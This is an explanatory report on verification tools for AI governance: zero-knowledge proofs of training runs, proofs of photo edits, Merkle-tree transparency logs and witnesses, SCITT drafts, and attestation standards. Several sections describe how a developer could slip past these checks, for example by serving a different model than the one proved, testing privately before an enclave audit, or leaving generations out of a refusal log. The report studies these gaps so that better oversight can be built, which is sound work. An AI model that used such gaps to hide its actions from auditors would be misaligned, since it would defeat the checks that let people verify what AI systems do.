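Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a frontier model's pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. Baker and colleagues put the overhead of existing methods at about 500,000 times the cost of training. In a June 2026 blueprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that a different design could cut the developer's overhead to roughly 2–10%.

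Before training, the developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure. During training, the GPUs would hash six intermediate results in each layer, and devices on the network would hash the traffic between servers, much like the taps in Cankaya and colleagues' design. An auditor would then pick steps at random. The developer would rerun each chosen step and prove that it matched the recorded hashes and the committed procedure.

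The design avoids converting values to whole numbers by writing the rounding rules of floating-point arithmetic as constraints, which takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. Checking every operation in one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model this way would take 1,024 GPUs about 170 years, according to the blueprint's figures.

The auditor would therefore check only a sample of the results within each step. If 1% of the numbers in a table were wrong, 4,605 random checks would miss all the errors about once in 10^20 attempts. If only 0.1% were wrong, the auditor would need ten times as many checks for the same confidence.

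| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Proving one sampled step at 405 billion parameters | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Projection |
| All proofs for a $100 million run | $326,000 | Projection |
| Time to build a working proof of concept | About 36 months | Projection |

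The sampling should work well against a developer who hides a large violation of a computing limit. If a developer trained on twice the declared data, half of the steps would use data outside the commitment, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. The network devices could expose extra training steps by counting messages.

The blueprint lists thirteen open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the riskiest is proving the backward calculation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done for even a million-parameter language model. If it can't be done, they would have to redesign the whole method.

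The design also leaves out some of the ways companies train today. It covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning. It does not yet cover training across several data centres. Within a server, one common type of communication between GPUs can be made repeatable, but the available methods cut its speed by 64–89%. Hardware faults may also cause 100–1,000 silent errors in a large run, and an auditor would have to tell these apart from cheating.

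The word "possible" in the title therefore refers to a research plan. The 2–10% range combines a measurement from a much smaller model with several estimates, and it would not apply to many current frontier models even if every estimate were right.

### Proofs of edited photographs

A zero-knowledge proof could establish that a cropped photograph consists of specified rows and columns of a picture with a valid signature from a certified camera. This is a stronger statement than the editing program's own record establishes. The original picture is the witness (the proof's secret input), so a newspaper could crop out a bystander's face without ever releasing the original.

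Some edits need only simple constraints. For a crop, each published pixel must equal the pixel at the corresponding place in the original. For a conversion to black and white, each grey value must be a fixed weighted sum of red, green and blue. For a resize, each new pixel must be an average of neighbouring pixels in the original. An edit by an AI tool that fills in part of a picture would need a proof about a neural network, which would take much more computation.

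The prover must show that the hidden original matches the hash the camera signed, and this step usually takes the most computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that SHA-256 needs 7,500 constraints for each 64-byte block. An uncompressed 30-megapixel photograph has about 1.4 million blocks, or about 10 billion constraints. At the speed they assume for one GPU, proving the hash alone would take about three hours.

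Better methods have brought that down. In *VerITAS* (2024), Datta, Chen and Boneh reported that proving edits to a camera-signed 30-megapixel photograph took just over thirteen minutes, and checking the proof took less than a second. The proving time might be acceptable for a news agency's most important pictures, but it is slow for an editor on deadline.

A proof of this kind would not have helped with the Nikon fault, because the fake picture had a genuine signature and an editor could have proved that they had only cropped it. Readers also have to judge whether an edit is misleading, since a correctly proved crop can remove the context that explains a scene.

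### What a proof leaves open

A developer could prove something about one model and then serve customers a different one, just as it could after a test in an enclave. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A proof with every reply would let customers who check it detect the switch, but a regulator would learn nothing from these proofs about another model that the company uses internally.

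South and colleagues suggest that providers save money by answering immediately and producing a proof only when a customer challenges a reply. A late proof is slightly weaker because it shows that the provider has a model that could have produced the reply, but not that this model did so at the time. Similarly, Song points out that a valid proof shows that the provider has a correct record of the computation, but not which GPU performed it.

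The inputs may also be misleading, for example if the developer trained the model on the benchmark. In pre-training, a proof can show that each batch came from the committed dataset, but the developer chose that dataset. The blueprint would let an auditor run a public classifier on samples of the data, but this would detect forbidden material only if the classifier recognised it.

Like an attestation report, a proof does not cover other work in the same data centre. The blueprint uses network devices to look for undeclared work, but these devices do not monitor traffic between GPUs inside a server.

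### Proofs compared with enclaves

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The chip maker's keys, hardware and firmware, and the approved software | Mathematical assumptions and the proof software |
| Slowdown for inference | About 1–3% on well-configured systems | Roughly 40–95 times in the 2026 systems above |
| Who can see the data during the computation | Nobody outside the enclave | The prover |
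| What the evidence shows | Which software the chip loaded | That the output follows from the committed weights |

The mathematical assumptions differ between systems. The system South and colleagues used needs a set of public numbers whose creation also produces a secret, and anyone who kept that secret could forge proofs. Many people therefore create the numbers together, which is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead. Xia and colleagues note that such systems avoid the elliptic-curve mathematics that a large quantum computer could break.

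Errors in the software are a more immediate worry. If a programmer leaves out one constraint, the verifier may accept false statements, and the proofs will look normal. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, but only tested the programs that carry it out, and tests cannot rule out mistakes. Solberg altered each message in a sample proof, one at a time, and confirmed that the verifier rejected every altered version.

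The two sides of a treaty could at least inspect the same proof software and each write their own verifier, but they cannot inspect a chip maker's signing keys in that way. The extra computation a proof requires is therefore easiest to justify when the party checking it does not trust the country where the chips were designed. A company that wants to reassure ordinary customers has less reason to use a proof, because an enclave requires far less computation.

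## Tamper-evident logs

An attestation report or a zero-knowledge proof can pass every check and still mislead, because its owner decides who sees it. A developer who ran twenty tests can show a regulator only the best result. A company can tell one customer that it runs version 4 of a program and another that it runs version 5. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public record to which entries can only be added, built so that outsiders can detect any later change.

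### Eight entries and three hashes

Engineers usually build these logs as Merkle trees, or trees of hashes. Take a log with eight entries. The operator hashes each entry, which gives the hashes *a* to *h*, then hashes these in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left:

*ab* = H(*a*, *b*), *cd* = H(*c*, *d*), *ef* = H(*e*, *f*), *gh* = H(*g*, *h*)

*abcd* = H(*ab*, *cd*), *efgh* = H(*ef*, *gh*)

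root = H(*abcd*, *efgh*)

The operator signs the root and publishes it with the number of entries. Changing an entry would change its hash and every hash above it, up to the root.

Suppose a user has a copy of the sixth entry and wants proof that it is in the log. The user computes the entry's hash, *f*, and the operator sends the hashes *e*, *gh* and *abcd*. The user combines *e* and *f* to get *ef*, combines that with *gh* to get *efgh*, and combines that with *abcd* to get a root hash. If it matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. To fake this inclusion proof, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

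The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. Eight entries (2^3) need three hashes, and a billion entries (slightly less than 2^30) need 30. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a billion entries is 960 bytes.

A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. Say the user saved the root when the log had six entries and now sees a root for eight:

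old root = H(*abcd*, *ef*)

new root = H(*abcd*, H(*ef*, *gh*))

The operator sends *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*, and the user computes both roots from them. If the operator had altered the second entry in the meantime, the new tree would have a different *abcd*, and no single value would fit both roots. By the formula in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a growth proof for a log with a billion entries contains at most 31 hashes.

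### The precedent of web certificates

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A certificate authority can issue a certificate for a bank's website to the wrong person because it was careless or because someone broke into its systems. Browsers would accept the certificate, and without a log the bank might never find out.

With Certificate Transparency, the authority sends each new certificate to one or more logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate. The website shows the timestamp to visitors' browsers, which can refuse any certificate that lacks one. The bank, or a company it hires, regularly downloads the new entries and looks for certificates that the bank did not request. If one turns up, the bank can ask the authority to revoke it, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the authority.

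The logs make it hard to use a bad certificate in secret, though they do not prevent one from being issued. The system works because the bank knows which certificates it asked for and has a strong reason to check the logs. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda writes that a log nobody monitors is as useless as a backup nobody can restore.

A browser that accepts a time stamp relies on the log operator's promise to add the certificate, which may not be in the log yet. Anyone who keeps the time stamp can later request an inclusion proof, and an operator that cannot supply one has broken that promise. Some newer logs remove the delay. For example, Google's Go Checksum Database lists the hash of every version of the Go programming language's software packages that Google's download service has handled. Go's download tool checks an inclusion proof for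 each package before accepting it.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator could create a split view by keeping two logs, showing a targeted user the one that lists a malicious program and everyone else the one that does not. Each log only grows, so all its inclusion and growth proofs are valid. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing methods cannot rule this out, so they tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party.

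Users could expose a split view by comparing the roots they have received. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, lists several ways to organise this, including "gossip" between users, blockchains and witnesses.

A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last root it saw from a log. When the operator publishes a new root, it sends the witness a growth proof, and the witness signs the root if the proof is valid. Suppose a witness has signed the first log's root at 100 entries and the operator then asks it to sign the second log's root at 101. No growth proof can connect the two logs, so the witness refuses. Users' software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

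Running a witness takes few resources because it stores one root per log and checks only short proofs. Deciding how many signatures to require is harder. Valsorda built a demonstration log for a directory of encryption keys and required signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs of those witnesses share at least one member, so a split view would need that witness to sign both logs. If the rule were three out of ten, two groups of three might have no member in common, and the operator could show each group a different log. Valsorda notes that monitors of such a log would need to see signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses. Since 3 + 8 is more than 10, at least one witness must have signed both what the user saw and what the monitors saw.

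This arithmetic helps only if the shared witness is honest. Valsorda's company, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of its three witnesses. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but an AI company that wanted strangers to trust its log would need witnesses it did not control.

Witnesses do not read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness can confirm that everyone sees the same list, but someone else has to examine the firmware to check that it is legitimate.

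### Public lists of software for private AI services

A user who receives an attestation report can check its software hash against a public log of approved software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes such a log for the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

Apple committed to logging the measurements of all code that runs on the service. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the available servers' attested measurements against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with a match can read it. If Apple or an intruder ran a version that copied users' requests, devices would send it nothing unless it was listed publicly.

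Researchers also need a copy of the software to find out what a logged version does. Apple promised to publish every version within 90 days of logging it, or when relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A harmful version could therefore handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. The log would preserve the evidence, but it would not undo any leak of users' messages during that time.

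Apple publishes the compiled programs but only part of the security-critical source code, so researchers must work out much of the software's behaviour from machine code. To help them, Apple planned to provide a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and to pay rewards for important findings. The rewards give researchers a reason to read the log, much as a bank has a reason to look for false certificates.

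### From a log entry to source code

Even when a company publishes all its source code, users need evidence that the program in the log came from that code. In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and added code to updates that businesses and government agencies installed. The source code was unchanged, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Attestable Builds* to explain why the step from source code to program needs its own protection.

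The established solution is to make the build reproducible, so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file. This can take years, because details such as the build time or the order of files on disk can change the result. Debian, a free operating system, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and about 2% of the packages in its 2023 release still could not be reproduced. Builds that include digital signatures are especially hard to reproduce, because most signature methods need fresh random numbers. Signing keys caused a similar problem in Google's 2026 evaluation.

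An attestable build instead uses an enclave to provide evidence about a single build:

1. The enclave starts from a published system image, which the hardware measures.
2. It downloads the source code and build instructions and records their hash.
3. It compiles the program in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave. Build instructions can run any code, so the sandbox has to stop them from changing the recorded hash.
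4. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of the system image, the source code and the finished program.
5. The build service publishes the statement in a transparency log.

A user can then hash the downloaded program and look for a statement that links it to the source code. Hugenroth and colleagues tested the method on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with nine smaller programs and two large ones, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. Five of the smaller programs were Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible.

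| Set-up | Total time for all builds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | 1 h 22 min | – |
| Enclave with a standard sandbox | 1 h 34 min | 14% |
| Enclave with a hardened sandbox | 2 h 14 min | 62% |

These times exclude the average of 42 seconds it takes to start each enclave, which matters for a small program but not for Clang, which takes about an hour. The commonly quoted figure of 14% applies to the standard sandbox. An operator of a build service who expects hostile build instructions would probably choose the hardened sandbox, which takes longer.

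Attestable builds replace trust in the build service with trust in the hardware maker, which is Amazon in the prototype. If researchers later find a flaw in the enclaves, users can search the log for programs built on the affected hardware and reject them. Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest running the same reproducible build in enclaves from several manufacturers. Users could then trust a matching result if at least one manufacturer was honest, but developers would first have to make the build reproducible, work that attestable builds were meant to avoid.

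### A general standard for signed statements

Certificate Transparency, the Go database and Apple's log each serve one purpose. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The IETF published the paper in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard.

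In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about something, such as a program or a security test. If the details are large or secret, the statement can contain just their hash. The issuer sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature, applies its own admission rules and adds the statement to a log. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline. The service must log its admission rules so auditors can check whether it followed them.

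The standard requires logs to prevent split views but leaves the method to the logs' designers. It also leaves open what the statements are about, though Birkholz and colleagues wrote it mainly for software. They describe Certificate Transparency as a special case in which the statements are website certificates.

A receipt proves that the issuer made a statement, not that the statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that issuers may log some statements and hold back others, and advise users to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. That advice gives a developer a reason to log a good test score that it needs customers to accept, but no reason to log a bad one.

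Different SCITT logs have begun to work together. According to the IETF (2026) slides for the working group's July meeting, engineers registered one signed statement with two independent services, one running Microsoft's software, and verified both receipts. The group had nearly finished its planned work and was considering whether to wind down, take on new work under a new charter, or keep a list of uses that other groups could build on.

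### Workloads, evaluations and generated media

Several proposals for monitoring data centres, including Gloria Z's log and Cankaya and colleagues' wiretap design, depend on hashes of declared work or traffic. Merkle trees suit this kind of record because the verifier doesn't have to store every hash. The hashes of a billion records take up 32 gigabytes, but a verifier who stored only the 32-byte root could check any record the operator produced, using 30 more hashes.

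A log of data-centre jobs is harder to check than a log of web certificates. A bank can recognise a false certificate because it knows what it ordered, but nobody outside a data centre knows which jobs ran there. Inspectors could not detect a false declaration just by reading the log, so they would have to open some of the records and rerun the work. A fully public log might also reveal too much. Birkholz and colleagues note that even a log of hashes can show the order in which a company built and released its products. A military data centre might also object to publishing its busy periods.

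For evaluations, Schnabl and colleagues' enclave would log every audit result, but a developer could test the model on a private machine first and use the enclave only once the model was likely to pass.

CoEvolution, an EU-funded research project, presented a broader plan at the July meeting. Each AI model would have a "bill of materials", a set of documents covering its datasets, risks, defences and assessment reports. The developer would sign each document and register it with a SCITT service. A buyer could then check which assessments a model was said to have passed, but would still have to judge the quality of those assessments.

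Dawkins (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Receipts*, proposes logging statements about AI-generated media. The organisation using the AI system would log a hash of each item it generated, along with its own legal identity and the system's name. Unlike a C2PA record stored inside a file, the log entry would survive if a website removed the file's metadata. The entry is hard to find again after a site has resized the picture, so Dawkins allows an optional fingerprint of the picture's appearance, as C2PA does, but acknowledges that a similar fingerprint is not cryptographic proof of a match.

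The same draft covers an exception in Article 50(4) for AI-generated text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A publisher could log the review. If the publisher claimed a substantial edit, the hash of the final text would have to differ from that of the original. This check would catch a publisher who had changed nothing, but not one who had only added a comma, because that would also produce a different hash.

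A logged statement would probably not satisfy the EU's code of practice by itself, because the code treats logging as an optional extra.

Permanent records also create a privacy problem, because nobody can delete an entry made by mistake. Dawkins bans names, email addresses and other personal identifiers from the log. Hashing them is not always enough, because email addresses are easy to guess. In the key directory, Valsorda uses a hash that anyone can check but only the operator can compute, using a secret key.

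### What never reaches the log

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) applies the standard to requests that an AI system refuses. Its example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which by Kamimura's account generated millions of harmful images in January 2026 while xAI said its safeguards were working. Outsiders could not check whether the system had refused anything.

Under the proposal, the system would log a hash of each request before any safety check, so that it could not record only the harmless ones. It would then log exactly one outcome for each request: a refusal, a generated answer or an error. Auditors could compare the number of requests with the number of outcomes. If the log contained 10,000 requests, 400 refusals, 9,580 answers and 10 errors, they would know that 10 outcomes were missing.

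But if the system answered another 500 requests without logging them, the totals would not change. Kamimura admits that a valid record of a refusal "does not prove that no unlogged generation occurred". The proposal also offers no protection if the AI provider and the log's operator collude.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a similar log for AI agents that make payments, sign contracts or take other consequential actions. An organisation with no stake in the agent's behaviour would keep the log. Each record would have a number and a hash linking it to the previous record, so the organisation would notice if record 56 were missing. But the company running the agent assigns the numbers, so if it never creates a record for a payment, the next action gets the next number, leaving no gap.

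The proposals by Kamimura, Emirdag and Dawkins are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit, not IETF standards. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Kamimura's January version expired on 3 August 2026, Emirdag's April version on 15 October and Dawkins's May version on 25 November. Dawkins's draft is marked as intended for the standards track, which is the author's aim, not an IETF decision.

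Kamimura suggests using secure enclaves and attestation to prevent omissions, but these would cover only the servers that attested, not any others the operator used to answer requests.

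## Which components are shared, and how far common standards connect the systems

Logs are the last component the three fields share. The table below shows how far each field has got with each component. "Deployed" means people already rely on the component for that field's purpose, and "piloted" means organisations have tried it on real equipment outside a laboratory. "Proposed" covers designs, drafts and laboratory programs. "Absent" would mean nobody had published a use for the component in that field.

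| Component | Compute governance | Third-party evaluation | Content provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | Proposed: AI services whose software an inspector could check | Piloted: the August 2026 tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Deployed: the protected clock in the Pixel 10 |
| Remote attestation | Piloted: NVIDIA's checks on data-centre chips | Piloted: the enclave's report in the Gemini tests | Deployed: the check a Pixel 10 must pass to get a certificate |
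| Signing keys and certificates | Piloted: the keys in NVIDIA's chips, used in the same checks | Piloted: the chip makers' keys behind the enclave's report | Deployed: Content Credentials in cameras and Adobe's software |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proposed: the blueprint for proving a training run | Proposed: laboratory proofs of test scores | Proposed: VerITAS, for edited photographs |
| Tamper-evident logs | Proposed: a log of hashed AI jobs | Proposed: a public registry of audit results | Proposed: DECORAIT, a registry of provenance records |

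No cell is rated "absent", but an expired Internet-Draft is enough for a rating of "proposed". NVIDIA's chip checks are a borderline case because the service is on general release but does not yet enforce a rule. Balan and colleagues describe DECORAIT, a blockchain registry that can find a picture's C2PA record from the picture's appearance after a website has stripped the record out.

Content provenance is the only one of the three fields with deployed systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to sign its pictures. But Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that C2PA's specifications do not achieve their claimed security goals. They describe their study, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, and they advise against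 relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

None of the systems in the table passes evidence from one field to another. For example, AI evaluations do not use a Pixel's certificate, and an evaluator's enclave report does not help an export official find a missing chip.

### Four degrees of sharing

Two systems may share only an idea. A Pixel phone and an H100 both measure their software and sign a report for a remote verifier. But different companies designed them and hold their keys, so someone who stole a Pixel's key could not use it to fake a report from an H100.

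Systems can also use the same algorithm or format. C2PA records are signed in COSE, a compact signature format from the IETF. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) notes that the log standard SCITT also uses COSE. Engineers in both fields can therefore reuse the same code libraries, but neither field depends on the other's suppliers staying in business or behaving honestly.

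A shared product ties systems together more closely. The Gemini tests ran in Confidential Space, which Isaac and colleagues describe as one of Google Cloud's existing confidential-computing services. They also used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, the kind of hardware an inspector might ask a data centre to use. If Intel or NVIDIA changed how its enclaves work, evaluators and inspectors would both have to adapt.

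Systems are most closely connected when they share an operating key or service. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture. It also runs the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks a GPU's signed evidence before a confidential program receives any secrets. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service also sends evidence from data-centre chips to NRAS. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the service, NRAS compares this evidence with NVIDIA's expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail.

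Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that the prototype for locating chips used confidential-computing features and measured the timing of messages to NVIDIA's attestation servers. NVIDIA built these features and servers to reassure cloud customers about privacy, and they now support export control as well.

Intel's attestation service shows how such a dependence works in practice. Intel (2026) explains what happens when a customer wants to check an Intel confidential virtual machine together with its NVIDIA GPUs:

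1. The customer's software collects separate evidence from the virtual machine and from up to eight GPUs.
2. Intel checks the evidence about the virtual machine and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS.
3. NRAS returns a signed token, a short data file that lists its findings.
4. Intel checks the certificate on NVIDIA's token and puts the findings inside a token of its own.

If NRAS is down, Intel issues no token, even for the half of the evidence it could have checked itself. A long delay can also cause the customer's nonce to expire, so the customer has to start again. Intel offers a local program that checks GPU evidence without calling NRAS for a verdict. The program still gets the expected measurements and the list of revoked certificates from NVIDIA, so it protects customers against some outages but leaves them dependent on NVIDIA.

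A safety tester using Intel's service and an export official using Fleet Intelligence would therefore both depend on the same NVIDIA service. They might be checking different chips, though, because Fleet Intelligence cannot attest an H100 like the one in the Gemini tests.

One field depends directly on another's supplier only when they share a product, key or service. Compute governance and third-party evaluation are closely linked in this way, because both would rely on enclaves from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Content provenance shares some formats with them but uses its own devices, certificate authorities and trust list. Google is the main overlap, since it makes the Pixel and hosted the Gemini tests, but these roles involve different products.

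### The roles in remote attestation

The IETF published the RATS architecture as RFC 9334 in January 2023. Its main contribution is a common vocabulary. An attester produces evidence about itself, and a verifier appraises that evidence and issues an attestation result. A relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware.

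These roles fit systems in all three fields:

| Role | NVIDIA's chip checks | Gemini tests | Pixel 10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The GPU | The enclave | The phone |
| Verifier | NVIDIA | Google | Google's certificate authority |
| Relying party | The data centre's operator, or an inspector | The outside tester and Google | Anyone who checks the picture |
| Endorser | NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA | Google |

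In every column, the verifier is a company that made or hosts the equipment. RATS allows one organisation to hold several roles, so the word "verifier" does not imply independence. An inspector who hears that a system has a verifier should ask who it is.

The IETF document describes two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a result and shows that result to anyone who asks. The Pixel works roughly like this, with the certificate as the result. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier, as an employer sends a job applicant's details to a screening agency.

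The route that attestation messages take determines which of them need a common format. In the passport model, many different relying parties may have to read the attestation result, so a common format matters most for results. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier without reading it, so only the verifier has to understand it.

The IETF left the layout and meaning of RATS messages to other standards, and it did not specify how a verifier confirms an attester's signature. Two products can therefore both follow RATS and still be unable to read each other's evidence.

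Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *TrustMee* that each enclave platform has its own evidence format and its own checking software. Cloud companies add further wrapping to the evidence. Trustee, an open-source verifier, has to treat Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines as four platforms, because evidence from Microsoft's cloud differs from evidence taken directly from the hardware. Each added platform or format puts more code inside the verifier, and a bug in any of it could compromise all the verifier's results. Developers of verifiers therefore have a reason to support few platforms, which leaves makers of unusual chips without a standard way to have their evidence checked.

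In TrustMee, the attester instead supplies or points to a small program that checks its evidence. The verifier runs the program in a sandbox and reports the findings in a standard format. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues showed that this works for evidence from AMD's confidential virtual machines and from two kinds of Intel enclave. With hardware-accelerated cryptography, checking AMD's evidence took less than 3 milliseconds longer than in Trustee.

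A dishonest attester could supply a program that approves everything. TrustMee therefore includes the program's hash in the result, along with the signer's public key if the program is signed. The relying party no longer has to interpret unfamiliar evidence itself, but it still has to decide whether to trust the program.

TrustMee uses the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard IETF format with agreed names for common facts, such as the nonce and whether the device started up securely. NVIDIA uses EAT too. In Intel's published sample token, the entry for each GPU has eight items with general names and 22 whose names begin with "x-nvidia". The 22 include the results of comparing the GPU's driver and firmware with NVIDIA's expected values, which is much of what an inspector would want to know. Another company's software could read these items, but its programmers would need NVIDIA's documentation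 to know what each one means.

### Common signatures without common meanings

Signature formats are more mature than attestation formats and are a good test of what a common standard can achieve. For example, an engineer might build a program that checks the COSE signature on a photograph, then want to use it on other evidence about AI.

A system that uses COSE would initially have no trouble with a signed entry from a SCITT log, which also uses COSE, but it would have trouble with Intel's attestation token, which is a JSON Web Token and uses a different signature format. Kamimura warns that choosing the JSON format limits interoperability with systems built on COSE.

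Even with the log entry, the program could confirm only that a certain key signed certain data. It could not determine whether to accept the signer. C2PA keeps a trust list for photographs, and a company's place on that list does not show that it is competent to test AI models. The program also could not interpret the entry, because C2PA's vocabulary has standard terms for cropping a picture but not for passing a safety test.

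C2PA has gone furthest towards solving these problems within its own field. It defines the format, standard assertions and a trust list, and runs a conformance programme. A newspaper's software and Adobe's can therefore interpret a Canon camera's record in the same way. The signer can still misuse an agreed term. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a record can claim human authorship and have a valid signature even if an AI model generated the picture.

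Standards for zero-knowledge proofs are much further behind. Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for the proofs, and no common way to distribute them outside particular ecosystems such as blockchains. They say one reason is that research moves quickly, so the technology keeps changing while standards are being set. By contrast, an X.509 certificate can hold either an RSA or an ECDSA signature, two common types, without changes to the surrounding systems.

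The lack of a standard can make proofs hard to combine. Suppose a developer proves that it trained a model on approved data, and later proves that a reply came from a model it had committed to. A customer needs to know that both proofs concern the same model. But the two proof systems may convert the weights to whole numbers in different ways, so their commitments may not match. A further proof could show that both commitments contain the same weights, though Balan and colleagues are unsure that this would be efficient. They cite one system, ZKAUDIT, that links proofs of training and inference directly, so the obstacle can be overcome.

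Credentials for AI agents have similar problems. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed products that let an agent prove which system it is and on whose behalf it acts. The products use incompatible formats, rely on different trusted authorities, and have different definitions of what it means for one agent to delegate a task to another. A common format would not resolve the differences over authorities and delegation.

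### A draft framework that combines the parts

Kamimura's Verifiable AI Provenance Framework is the most direct attempt to join attestation, logs and signatures. It is meant for automated decisions with serious consequences, such as a medical diagnosis or a financial trade, and it assigns existing standards to three layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Show that nobody has altered the records | SCITT, with COSE signatures |
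| Provenance | Record what the system decided, when and from what inputs | Separate rules for each industry, with C2PA in a supporting role |
| Accountability | Show which system and organisation were responsible | RATS and EAT |

A bank's trading system could use all three. A SCITT log would identify the approved version of the software, an attestation report would show that a protected machine had loaded it, and signed records would list each trade the software made. Kamimura argues that SCITT deals with software before it runs and RATS with a machine's state at one moment, so neither covers the decisions that follow.

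Adopting the framework would not be enough to make two systems work together, because it defines no message formats, protocols or programming interfaces. It leaves the details to "profiles" for each industry. The draft describes one existing profile, for algorithmic trading, which Kamimura also wrote. It lists medicine, vehicles, public administration and energy as possible areas for later profiles, but not outside testing of AI models or the verification of computing limits. An evaluator and an arms-control inspector who both adopted the framework would still have to agree on what a record of a test or a training run should contain.

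EAT's location field is one example of what remains to be settled. Kamimura suggests using it to record the country where an AI system produced an answer, which might interest an export official, but the framework does not set rules for determining the machine's location. One operator might time signals from trusted landmarks while another types in an address, and both tokens could pass the same format check.

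Kamimura also overstates what the logs can prove. The draft says auditors can use inclusion and growth proofs, together with numbered records, to confirm that they have received every record, but these methods cannot reveal a decision that the system never recorded.

The framework is an individual Internet-Draft dated July 2026 and expires on 22 January 2027 unless Kamimura renews it. Its stated purpose is to start discussion of whether the IETF should do any such work.

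### The case for building on commercial products

Gloria Z makes the fullest case for sharing components. It would be hard to persuade large AI companies to give up profit for burdensome compliance procedures, but many of them already use enclaves to sell privacy. Governments could therefore start from equipment that companies have bought and tested with customers.

The argument depends on how much of the auditor's problem is also the customer's. Gloria Z builds up the problem in stages:

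1. A customer runs their own program on a rented machine and needs to know that the operator cannot read or alter it.
2. A customer sends data to someone else's program, such as a photo-storage app, and also needs to know what that program does with it.
3. The program is an AI service, so the protection has to extend to the GPUs, and the model's owner wants the weights kept secret too.
4. A regulator needs to know that the service follows the rules and that no other computing is going on.

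Companies have commercial reasons to solve the first three stages. For example, they need to fit large models into groups of protected chips and let outsiders audit their software without revealing trade secrets. The fourth stage goes beyond what they sell, since someone using a private chatbot wants to know that the machine handling their messages is secure but has no reason to care what the other machines in the building are doing.

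Supporters also expect common parts to attract more scrutiny. Gloria Z observes that a security component tends to become a public good when parties who distrust each other depend on it, as happened with the Linux kernel and the main encryption methods. The same may be starting to happen with chips. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for security chips, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues argue that when every chip maker writes its own checking library, no single library gets the sustained attention that a common one might.

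More scrutiny helps only if outsiders can inspect the component. Anyone can read the Linux kernel's source code, but NVIDIA's security processors are mostly closed, and chip factories are even harder to inspect. A closed chip doesn't become much easier to audit because millions of customers use it.

Small evaluators have the strongest practical reason to share components. OpenMined spent nearly a decade developing PySyft, with more than 400 contributors. Much of the work went into problems that academic research had largely overlooked, such as connecting two organisations without opening new holes in their firewalls, or handling software updates that they install at different times. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute could both use PySyft in 2026 without repeating that work, and NIST plans to use it in its own research on evaluations. An evaluator that distrusted OpenMined could read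 the code, but it would have less choice about the enclave, which in the 2026 tests belonged to the company whose model was being tested.

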